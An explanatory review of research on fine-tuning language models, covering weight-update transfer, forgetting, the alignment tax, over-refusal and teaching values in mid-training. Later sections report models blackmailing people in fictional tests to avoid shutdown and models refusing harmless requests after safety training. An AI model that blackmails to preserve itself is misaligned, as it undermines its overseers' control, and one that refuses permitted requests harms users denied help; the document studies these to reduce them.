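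They tested transfer on the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash to see whether it still works on a model that has had extensive reinforcement learning. The behaviour they taught was concern for animal welfare, which rose from 39.2 to 54.3 with transfer, slightly more than the 50.3 reached with direct tuning. Preference decisiveness fell from 67.7 to 63.4 with transfer and to 56.8 with direct tuning. Separation fell from 83.8 to 79.5 with transfer and to 77.0 with direct tuning.

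The result is encouraging because transfer did better without teaching the model less. But direct tuning also did far less damage than it had to the smaller models, so transfer had less to prevent. The general ability scores were nearly identical, at 85.2 and 85.6. Nutter and colleagues hadn't optimised the training settings for this model, and both methods instilled the documents' beliefs less strongly than before. The 2.5-point difference in separation comes from a single training run and could easily be smaller or larger in another.

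### Where transfer falls short

After the first stage, transfer scored an average of 32 points below direct tuning on Llama's behaviour, and it nearly failed on undue optimism, scoring 17 against 82 for direct tuning. A laboratory that wanted that behaviour would have got little from the transferred model, however coherent its preferences were. In a related experiment on Olmo 3, the transferred instruct model never treated the documents' invented entities as real in free-form answers.

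Raising the strength of the update doesn't always solve this. It brought out the effect of the harmful-advice conversations, but in the false-facts experiment it quickly broke the model. A developer has to test several values of α, and the best one for the trained behaviour may not be the best for everything else.

More training can strengthen a weak behaviour, but it can also remove the advantage of transfer. When the second stage used KTO, a form of preference optimisation that uses single replies labelled good or bad, the average difference in behaviour on Llama shrank from 32 points to 2. The results were uneven across behaviours, with the transferred model now about 32 points ahead on optimism, 28 behind on animal welfare, and behind by less on the other two.

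On Qwen, the transferred models were also worse at following instructions after the KTO stage, scoring 9.5 points lower on IFEval than the directly tuned models. Largely because of this, they had lost 10.8 points of general ability since the start, compared with 9.1 for direct tuning, even though they had been ahead after the first stage.

Another version of the second stage, which used supervised fine-tuning, reversed the result for preferences on Llama. Decisiveness was 44.8 for the transferred models and 52.6 for the directly tuned ones, and separation was also about 2 points lower for the transferred models. A laboratory that plans further training after transfer can't assume that the coherence it preserved will last, so it should repeat its tests after each stage.

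Some changes may be impossible to learn by training the base model. Nutter and colleagues suggest that transfer works well for documents because learning from them has little to do with what post-training changes. They expect problems when the aim is to suppress a behaviour that the model must already show, such as cheating to obtain a reward. The same would apply if the help-desk firm wanted to stop its assistant from apologising in every reply. A base model doesn't have this habit, so training it may produce an update that doesn't correct the habit in the instruct model.

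Transfer also makes problems harder to notice during training. The loss shows how well the base model is learning, but the finished model doesn't exist until the developer adds the update to the instruct model. To catch a fault early, the developer has to add the update from each of several saved checkpoints and test the results.

The method also requires a base checkpoint with the same architecture as the instruct model, so that every number in the update has a matching weight. The instruct model should have been trained from that base. Another model of the same size won't work, because the same position in its weights may have a different function. Wu and colleagues report that they couldn't apply the method to Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-Next because no paired base version was available.

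## Whether the starting point or the training causes the loss

Fine-tuning an instruct model directly could damage it for either of two reasons, and each has a different remedy. Post-training may leave the model so fragile that almost any further training disturbs it. In that case, a developer should train the base model, then either rebuild its instruction-following or transfer the update to the instruct model. Alternatively, the instruct model may be sound, and the damage may come from poorly matched data or a learning rate that is too high. A developer could then keep the instruct model and train it more carefully.

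### How a weight update damages old behaviour

Let L_old be a loss that measures how badly a model performs its old tasks. For a small update Δ to the weights θ,

L_old(θ + Δ) ≈ L_old(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the gradient of L_old and H is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If earlier training brought the weights to a minimum of L_old, then g is zero and the update raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ.

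The direction of an update can matter more than its size. In a model with only two weights and H = diag(100, 1), the loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. The update (0.1, 0) raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The update (0, 0.5) is five times as long but raises the loss by only ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125.

The starting checkpoint fixes H. It also shapes Δ, along with the data and the training method, because a model learns by correcting its own errors and different checkpoints make different errors. An instruct model could be a bad starting point because its weights are sensitive, or because training it produces updates in damaging directions.

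The approximation fails when the weights are not at a minimum. A base model is far from a minimum for refusing dangerous requests, and even an instruct model's training rarely ends at one for the particular behaviour a developer tests. The term gᵀΔ then matters, and if it is negative, the old behaviour may improve. The approximation also fails for large updates, because the curvature changes along the way. Benchmarks count answers as right or wrong, so a small rise in loss can flip many answers or none. Nobody can compute H in full for a large model, because with 8 billion weights it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

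### One set of documents, several checkpoints

Nutter and colleagues trained Olmo 3 32B on the same animal-welfare documents from different starting checkpoints. The model has two post-training branches, Instruct and Think (the reasoning version), which split from the same mid-trained checkpoint. The team trained a separate LoRA adapter at that checkpoint and at each branch's supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and final checkpoints. They then added each adapter to every checkpoint on its branch. The table shows the results on the two final models.

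| | No adapter | Adapter trained before post-training | Adapters trained at later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct: preference decisiveness | 61.3 | 63.4 | 31.9–44.2 |
| Instruct: real versus made-up separation | 72.1 | 69.5 | 41.8–48.7 |
| Instruct: expression of the value | – | 42.4 | 57.0 (final checkpoint) |
| Think: preference decisiveness | 33.2 | 35.3 | 18.0–21.6 |
| Think: real versus made-up separation | 34.8 | 32.0 | 18.1–20.3 |
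| Think: expression of the value | – | 51.0 | 55.1 (final checkpoint) |

Only the adapter trained before post-training left the models' preferences intact. All the later adapters did substantial damage, including those trained right after supervised fine-tuning. Those adapters were also slightly mismatched with the final model, which counts against the idea that an adapter does less harm whenever it runs on a checkpoint other than the one it was trained on.

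Weaker learning might explain some of the difference on the Instruct branch, where the value was expressed 14.6 points less strongly. It explains the Think branch poorly, because the gap in expression there was only about 4 points, yet the later adapters still cut decisiveness by more than a third.

Since the team added all the adapters to the same final weights, H was the same for each of them, and the difference must come from the updates. The experiment therefore shows that training on these documents after post-training produces a more harmful update than training on them before it, not that an instruct model's weights are unusually sensitive.

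The team's harmful-advice experiment on Qwen3-14B suggests that the size of the update is not the main problem. Measured by the size of the matrix B, the base model's financial-advice adapter was slightly larger than the instruct model's (1.66 against 1.57). Yet with the base model's adapters at 2.5 to 3 times their trained strength, 87 to 92% of the instruct model's replies were still coherent. With the instruct model's own medical-advice adapter, that share fell below 80% at 1.25 times the trained strength.

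The Olmo result covers only one behaviour and one model family. The Think scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because even without an adapter the final Think model gave real entities only a 77% probability of being real, compared with 94% for the Instruct model. Nutter and colleagues suspect a problem with the chat format and compare results only within the same checkpoint.

### What documents take away, and what careful training saves

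Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, provide evidence for both explanations. They trained four instruct models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on either 5,000 synthetic news passages that changed facts about known entities or 3,226 biomedical documents. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on the news passages.

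| | New facts | Instruction-following | Hard mathematics | Code | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 57.2 | 27.4 | 56.1 | 49.5 |
| Instruct model | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Full training | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 | 52.3 |
| Full training, lower learning rate | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 | 53.6 |
| LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 | 52.7 |
| Full training on the model's own rewording | 42.9 | 63.9 | 28.3 | 71.3 | 51.5 |
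| Split-context distillation | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 | 54.1 |

Full training did the most damage to the skills that post-training had improved most. Across seven benchmarks, the gain from post-training and the later loss correlated at 0.83 to 0.98 for three of the models, and at 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pulls an instruct model back towards its base. Their correlations are probably a little too high, because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the same instruct score. If that score is high by luck, both look larger than they are.

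Qwen3-8B fits the account less well. Its base version scored 47.4 on a hard knowledge test and its instruct version 34.7, so a return towards the base should have raised the score. Training the instruct version on the news passages lowered its score to 26.9. The same model lost nothing in instruction-following, mathematics or code when trained on the biomedical documents. Before training, it could already answer 75% of the biomedical questions but only 16% of those about the news, so the amount of new material may matter as much as the starting point. The team also chose learning rates separately for the two sets, which may have contributed to the difference.

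The last five rows of the table all have the same starting point. Lowering the learning rate reduced the gain in new facts from 25 points to 21 and the loss in mathematics from 25 points to less than 5. For Llama 3.1 8B, a lower rate kept 13.8 of the 15 points gained and cut the loss in instruction-following from 17 points to 3. These results are slightly optimistic because the team chose the rates using the same benchmarks. Still, much of the damage attributed to starting from an instruct model may come from training it harder than necessary.

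LoRA showed a similar tradeoff between learning and forgetting on this model. On Qwen2.5-3B it did better, matching full training on the new facts (45.0 against 44.6) while losing far less mathematical ability. However, the team used the same learning rate for all methods, and LoRA usually needs a higher one than full training, so the adapters may have learned less than they could have.

Split-context distillation changes the model's training target. A frozen copy of the instruct model reads the beginning of a document and gives a probability for each possible next token in the following sentence. The model in training has to match these probabilities without seeing the beginning, so it must store the missing information in its weights. It learned more facts this way than through ordinary training and lost only 3 points on instruction-following. An instruct model can therefore be trained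 on documents without severe damage.

Another remedy is to replay assistant turns, the model's usual work, during training. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports that ordinary factual fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 28 points or more on each benchmark that required written answers. With replay, the average loss was 3 points or less on every general benchmark, and the model learned about as much.

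### Whose replies the model learns from

When the training data are conversations, a developer can also choose where the replies come from. On-policy replies are sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy replies come from people or other models. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, always starting from an instruction-tuned model. The off-policy runs used supervised fine-tuning on replies generated by a 70-billion-parameter model. The on-policy runs used GRPO, with a reward for each correct reply. The table gives the points gained on the new task, then the average points lost on other tasks, including mathematics and safety.

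| Model and new task | Supervised: gained / lost | GRPO: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-following | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
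| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The same instruct model could lose 38 points or none, depending on how the team trained it. A fragile start can't explain that contrast.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best results at equal success on the new task, so weaker learning doesn't explain why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting.

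Reinforcement learning differs from supervised tuning in several ways, and both teams tried to find which one reduces forgetting. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, learning from wrong answers didn't seem to protect the model. A method that trained only on the model's own fresh, correct replies caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while one that used right and wrong replies from elsewhere caused about as much as supervised tuning. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, and this made little difference except when they taught instruction-following to Llama models.

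The replies also have to come from a recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues sampled them once from the starting model and reused them, forgetting was still severe. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on general knowledge, the loss was 34.6 points, more than the 28.9 with another model's replies. When they sampled new replies at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. Once training changes a model, its old replies no longer quite match what it would write. Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting in supervised tuning, but the model then failed to reach the same score on the new task, even after more passes.

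*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses the advantage of reinforcement learning in a simplified theoretical model. In that model, supervised training on new data alone ends with none of the old behaviour, and mixing in a share λ of old examples keeps a share λ of it. The reinforcement learning aims at a target that already includes the old behaviour, so part of its advantage comes from the set-up. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) also warns that such comparisons depend on the target as well as the training objective.

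The help-desk firm can't simply switch to on-policy data, because if the instruct model has never seen the firm's product codes, it won't produce a correct answer to reward. But the firm could train on its own question-and-answer pairs mixed with the model's replies to other requests. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests this kind of mixture on a sequence of tasks. The team generated replies from 10% of the earlier prompts and replayed only those that scored well. In the hardest case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended 13.93 points lower on earlier tasks without replay and 0.65 points lower with it.

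Training measurements also reflect how well the data suit a model. When Wu and colleagues trained both versions of Qwen3-8B on the same examples, the instruct model started with the higher loss described earlier and a gradient 3.25 times as large as the base model's. Its gradient then dropped sharply, while the base model's fell more gradually. By the last of the 61 steps, the gradients were about equal, but the instruct model's loss was still 2.4% higher.

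These measurements show how well each model fitted the new examples, not how much it forgot. The larger gradient, like the higher loss, could arise because post-training made the model harder to change or because the examples were unsuitable. To separate the two explanations, the team could have repeated the measurements with replies the instruct model wrote itself. If the initial gap had disappeared, the problem would have been the examples rather than the starting point.

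### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose one measure to cover all these cases, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the tuned model π on prompts x from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) log(π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)),

averaged over the prompts. It is zero if the two models give every reply y the same probability, and it grows when the tuned model rarely gives replies that were common before.

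Suppose a question has two equally good answers and the original model gives the first 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both, so it doesn't shift the split, and the divergence stays at zero. A supervised dataset that contains only the second answer may push the split to 10:90. The divergence is then 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9), or about 1.76, although the tuned model is no more accurate.

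The team tested the idea by taking a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and training it further on digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one. Whichever training method the team used, forgetting of the clothing task closely followed the KL divergence on the digits (R² = 0.96, where 1 means that the divergence accounts for all the variation in forgetting). When the team used supervised training with the correct labels that required the least change from the original network, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This suggests that what the model learns to output matters more than the algorithm.

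The same network provides a test of the second-order account. The Fisher matrix serves as H when the loss measures how far predictions have moved from the original model's, so the size of the update weighted by this matrix should track forgetting. Its R² was only 0.58, compared with 0.34 for the total unweighted change in the weights. Curvature therefore seems to matter, but the formula predicted forgetting poorly in this test, perhaps because training moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

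For language models, the evidence on KL divergence is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues found an R² of 0.71 in their own experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit. Padmanabhan and colleagues, using documents, found correlations from −0.55 to 0.54, each from just six models. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relationship without testing it and builds further results on it.

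The disagreement may arise because the divergence is measured on the new task, while forgetting concerns the old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting the divergence on new data prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. News passages differ greatly from a user's requests, so a model might change little on one and a great deal on the other. A developer can still use KL divergence to compare runs on similar conversations, but it can't replace tests of the skills that matter.

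### Why a base model can be fragile too

A base model can also be a fragile starting point. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints from different points in the pre-training of OLMo-1B and gave each the same instruction tuning, with a learning rate chosen separately for each. The base model improved throughout pre-training, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% worse on standard benchmarks than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion.

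To find out why, the team pre-trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their weights. Noise of the same size did more damage to the models with longer pre-training. In terms of the expansion, noise with variance γ² in every weight raises the loss at a minimum by an average of

½γ² × (the sum of the diagonal entries of H).

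The result suggests that longer pre-training leaves a model at a sharper minimum, where an update of a given size does more harm. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. However, fine-tuning updates aren't random, so they could move the model less or more along the sharpest directions than random updates would.

It is unclear how far this applies to the models developers use now. Springer and colleagues found no decline in tuned performance for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Llama 3 8B, pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, had about 1,900. If the ratio matters most, some popular small models may be in the fragile range, but two model sizes are too few to infer that safely.

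This finding doesn't favour either the base model or its instruct version, because both have been through the same pre-training. A developer who switches to the base model may therefore still need a low learning rate.

### Which explanation fits which data

In ordinary next-token training on documents, the starting point has a large effect. The Olmo experiment changed little else, and the damage came only from updates learned after post-training began. A laboratory that wants to instil values therefore has good reason to train on its documents before post-training, or to transfer an update from the base model. If it has only an instruct model, a lower learning rate or split-context distillation may prevent much of the skill loss. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not measure preferences or beliefs about what is real, so the laboratory would have to test those itself.

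When the training data is conversations, the replies and the training method explain more of the loss than the starting point does. The instruct models in Chen and colleagues' experiments lost almost nothing when they learned from their own recent replies. The starting point may still matter, because update transfer usually beat direct tuning in Wu and colleagues' tests, but unsuitable examples may explain part of that. The help-desk firm should try a lower learning rate and mix some of the model's own replies into the training data before it gives up on direct tuning.

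An experiment that tested every combination of starting model, data type and training method could separate these causes. The Olmo experiment varied the starting model but used only documents and one training method. Chen and colleagues compared training methods, always starting from an instruct model.

A fuller version could teach one set of invented product facts in three forms: documents, questions answered by another model, and questions answered by the instruct model with the facts in its prompt. The team would train both the base and the instruct model on each form, using full training, LoRA, and LoRA with replay of the instruct model's ordinary replies. They would then add the base model's weight updates to the instruct model, so that they could run the same tests on every finished model. Reinforcement learning would need a separate comparison using the questions, because documents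 provide no answer to score.

This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations. With four learning rates and three random seeds for each, the team would need 216 runs. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 10 million training tokens per run, the same arithmetic as for the Qwen post-training gives about 230 A100 GPU-hours, not counting the tests. The team could then compare models that have learned the new facts equally well. If the starting point is the main cause, updates from the base model should do less harm with all three forms of data. If poor fit is the main cause, that advantage should shrink or disappear when the instruct model learns from answers in its own words.

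## Alignment training before and after instruction tuning

The experiments so far mostly added facts, skills or a deliberately odd behaviour to a model whose publisher had already settled its values. A laboratory that builds its own model also has to decide when to teach those values. Most safety training comes after instruction tuning, when the model already works as an assistant, and it can damage what the model has learned. A laboratory can also put documents about those values into mid-training, before the model has learned to be an assistant, but later training may undo their effect.

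### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability a model loses through alignment training. Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), credit the name to the 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues that introduced InstructGPT, an early instruct model from OpenAI. Researchers had noticed that fine-tuned models failed some problems their base versions could solve. A later study by Lin and colleagues (not the team that moved updates between versions of Llama) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on people's preferences scores the replies. The study found losses in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

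For reasoning models, the usual name is the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it through the change

Δ_r = J_r(θ) − J_r(θ₀),

where J_r is performance on reasoning tasks, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model after it. If Δ_r is negative, the tax is the size of the drop. A model that falls from 60% to 55% has paid 5 points, and one that improves has paid nothing. This is a net figure, so it can hide forgetting that gains elsewhere have offset.

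Some of the alignment tax may be a change in form rather than lost knowledge. Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on instructions for up to ten passes, then briefly trained each resulting model on ordinary web text. They chose passages that Llama could already predict easily, to restore its familiarity with plain prose without teaching it much. After the early passes, this brought scores on two knowledge tests back to the base model's level or higher. After the later passes, scores stayed clearly below the base model's, so those models had also lost knowledge. These results suggest that moderate instruction tuning causes mostly recoverable loss, since few developers would make ten passes over one set of instructions.

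### How a later stage undoes an earlier one

Post-training usually runs supervised fine-tuning first and preference optimisation second. The second stage can undo part of the first because its loss does not measure how well the model retains what the first stage taught. For example, if a model has a single weight w and the two losses are w² and (w − 1)², minimising the first loss and then the second ends at w = 1, where the second loss is 0 and the first has risen to 1. Minimising their sum instead ends at w = 0.5, where each loss is 0.25. Real training stages stop well before fully minimising their loss, and most preference methods keep the model near its starting point, so the damage is usually partial.

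The loss in direct preference optimisation shows how the damage can happen. For a request x with a better reply y⁺ and a worse reply y⁻, it is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))]),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model as it was before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Only the difference between the two logarithms counts. If training halves the probability of the better reply and cuts the probability of the worse one to a tenth, the difference grows by log 5 and the loss falls. Yet the model has become less likely to write the better reply, which may be the kind that supervised fine-tuning had just taught it.

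In *PAFT*, Pentyala, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of forgetting in Mistral-7B. The base model averaged 60.9 across six benchmarks. The average was 60.7 after supervised fine-tuning alone, 63.3 after preference optimisation alone, and 63.5 after supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation. The team concluded that preference optimisation had discarded much of what supervised fine-tuning taught. But supervised fine-tuning had not raised the average, so there was no overall gain to discard. Its effects also remained visible on individual tests. The model with both stages scored 50.8 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, against 45.0 with preference optimisation alone, and 38.4 against 43.4 on school mathematics.

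Their results for Llama-3-8B are more persuasive. Training the two stages in sequence gave an average score of 58.8. When the team trained a separate adapter for each stage from the same base model and merged them, the average was between 60.9 and 65.8 across five merging methods. On Mistral, two of the five methods did worse than sequential training. Training the stages in sequence can therefore lower performance even when the data stay the same, but the effect varies by model.

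Developers can reduce the problem by training on several objectives at once. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a technical report on an open model from Nvidia, describes a main stage of reinforcement learning that covers all of its environments together, so every task influences each update. The report says this helps prevent regressions on individual tasks. Software engineering had its own stage because its attempts take much longer to generate, and RLHF came after that, so later stages could still disturb what the model learned in earlier ones.

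### Safety training of reasoning models

The clearest recent measurements of the tax come from reasoning models. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes safety training of s1.1-32B, one of the lightly trained models in Harmon and colleagues' comparison, on two datasets: SafeChain, whose replies reason about the request, and DirectRefusal, whose replies refuse almost at once. Average reasoning accuracy fell by 7.1% with SafeChain and by 30.9% with DirectRefusal, though DirectRefusal also made the model safer than SafeChain did. DirectRefusal lowered the scores of a DeepSeek reasoning model and LIMO by about 15 points each on a test of graduate-level science.

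*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives evidence that safety training does not reduce reasoning ability by a fixed amount. This challenges the survey mentioned above, which defines the safety tax by saying that safety training "inevitably" sacrifices general performance. The paper's premise is that safety examples do damage because people or other models wrote them, in a way the model being trained would not. Compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with DirectRefusal and 21.2% with R1-ACT, another safety dataset, and the models stayed as safe. Reasoning also suffered more when the examples were further from what the model would write.

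This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that instruct models forget little when they learn from their own recent replies. But a bare refusal contains almost no reasoning, so rewriting could also help by restoring the reasoning as well as the style. An experiment that varied reasoning and style separately would show whether a developer should collect longer examples or have the model write its own.

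### Over-refusal

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Suppose every training request containing the word "kill" is dangerous and should be refused. A model that judges the user's intent will refuse all of these requests, but so will a model that reacts to the word. Both have the same loss, so nothing in the data favours judging intent. To separate the two, the data must include harmless requests that look dangerous, paired with helpful answers.

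The help-desk firm could have this problem if it added a few hundred refusals to its training data to stop its assistant from explaining how to defeat safety devices. The assistant might then also refuse a technician who asked how to silence an alarm during maintenance. A test with only dangerous requests would not detect such mistaken refusals, so some of DirectRefusal's safety advantage could also come from refusing too readily. A developer who adds safety training should test the model on XSTest and on harmless questions from its actual users that sound risky.

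### Teaching character to a finished model

Some laboratories want alignment training to give a model a general character, which they may describe in a document called a constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic tried to correct a fault in its Claude 4 models. In some fictional tests, a model acting as a company's email agent sometimes resorted to blackmail after learning that the company was about to shut it down and that the person responsible was having an affair.

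Training Claude Sonnet 4 on similar situations, using about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined such an opportunity, lowered its average rate of misconduct over three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the team generated replies that also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. Just 3 million tokens of the assistant advising users about their own ethical dilemmas did equally well, and gave better results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. For this smaller set, Claude rewrote each reply in a final step to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

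In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report a similarly broad effect from work at OpenAI. They used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen beneficial traits. This improved results on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in subjects outside the training data, and the gains held up when users tried to undo them.

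Both projects suggest that character training can generalise well, but their main results measure behaviour, so they provide little evidence about the alignment tax. They also don't allow a clean comparison with late instruction tuning, because Kutasov and colleagues worked with both finished Claude models and their base models. The evidence of damage is much stronger for training on raw documents, as Nutter and colleagues' Olmo 3 experiment showed. A laboratory with a finished model therefore has more reason to teach values through conversations than through documents.

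### Values taught in mid-training

The argument for teaching values earlier is that post-training can demonstrate good behaviour in only a small fraction of the situations a model will encounter. Kutasov and colleagues think that elsewhere a model falls back on what pre-training taught it to expect of AI systems, and that much of this comes from science fiction. Training on documents that describe well-behaved AI systems could change those expectations before the model learns to be an assistant.

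Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added an extra 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved well when the stakes were high. Each test scenario offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The unaltered base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions from a textbook not used to generate the documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. Removing most existing text about AI from the training data helped less, with rates of 31% on the first set of questions and 22% on the textbook questions.

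All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference optimisation. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the good documents still chose the misaligned action much less often than the unaltered model, 9% of the time compared with 34%. In several settings, though, post-training slightly increased misalignment in models trained on the good documents. Tice and colleagues think the post-training safety data were a poor match for the documents, because the data dealt with misuse and toxic language, while the documents dealt with deception and the pursuit of power.

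The documents worked even when they were added only at the end of pre-training. A model that saw them only in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of them synthetic, chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model that saw about ten times as many spread throughout training. This matters to a laboratory that wants to revise its documents without training a new base model.

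Early alignment training also reduced ability. After post-training, average accuracy on seven ability benchmarks was 49% for the unaltered model and 45 to 47% for the three models trained on alignment documents. Instruction-following hardly changed, but the model trained on the documents throughout lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests. The team had the budget for only one run of each model, so part of the difference may be chance.

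Anthropic found the same direction of effect in larger models. Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave admirably, then on ordinary chat, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another 2026 study, Li and colleagues trained models on documents explaining a model specification, a written account of how a model should behave. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes that study's main finding as evidence that such documents can shape what a model learns from later alignment examples.

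### What later training does to early values

Whether the values last seems to depend on the training that follows. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model on the documents and then with reinforcement learning, and found that the benefit remained. But their reinforcement learning environments rewarded harmless behaviour, so the later training encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents.

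OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test of alignment midtraining without later safety training. The team trained one copy of a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents from Tice and colleagues about well-behaved AI systems, and another on the same number about badly behaved ones. A third copy had neither. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On questions like those in the documents, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less than in the original study. On most conversational tests, the copy trained on good examples did no better than the one trained on bad examples. In tests where the model acted as an agent, all three had similar average scores.

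The two copies trained on extra documents often did better in conversation than the copy without them, however the AI systems in the documents behaved. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, rather than teaching it to behave well. The team used only one kind of document and mixed in no ordinary text, so the effects of a better dataset might last longer.

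Baines and colleagues studied what happens when later examples conflict with the documents. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about a Charter for sharing the work fairly, and another on documents about keeping costs down. After ordinary instruction tuning, each trained on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. The documents determined how each model generalized from these examples. When the fair crew was no longer the cheapest, the Charter model picked the fair crew 90% of the time, and the other model picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

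Changing only 164 of the examples, at most about 80,000 tokens, reversed this. When those examples favoured the cheapest crew, the Charter model chose the fair crew 13% of the time, down from 90%. After the opposite change, the other model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. The Charter model retained its knowledge of the rules and endorsed them in conversation about as often as before, so a laboratory that only asked its model about its values would have missed the change.

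Later training can also weaken earlier learning that its examples don't cover. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used documents to teach models the rules of an invented programming language, then fine-tuned them on examples that used only half the rules. The models became worse at applying the other half, although no example contradicted those rules. The training method also mattered when the team transferred the Charter update to a Gemma 4 instruct model. Supervised examples produced a 34-point advantage over a control in choosing the fair crew, while reinforcement learning without written reasoning produced an advantage of only 8 points.

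The tasks are simple, and most results come from a single training run. The results still give a plausible explanation of the disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI. Values learned from documents last when later training supports them and fade when it ignores them, and a few contrary examples can quickly override them. Even in favourable conditions, the documents were a weak substitute for demonstrations. When demonstrations covered five of the Charter's seven rules, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

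### Blackmail in the Nemotron models

One experiment tested whether values trained in early persist through a longer post-training process. Cho and colleagues (2026) gave a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super base model further next-token training, half on documents about a constitution and half on ordinary text. A control model was trained only on ordinary text. Both models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Nutter and colleagues tested the released models on the blackmail scenario. As in their Qwen experiment, they also took the difference between the two models before any post-training and added it to the finished control. The table shows how often each model used blackmail.

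| | Before supervised fine-tuning | After it | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 37% | 45% |
| Documents in mid-training | 0% | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| Update transferred afterwards | – | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Cho and colleagues measured the figures in the first column, and Nutter and colleagues measured the rest, using 400 samples from each model. Small differences between the first column and the others could therefore come from differences in how the two groups tested.

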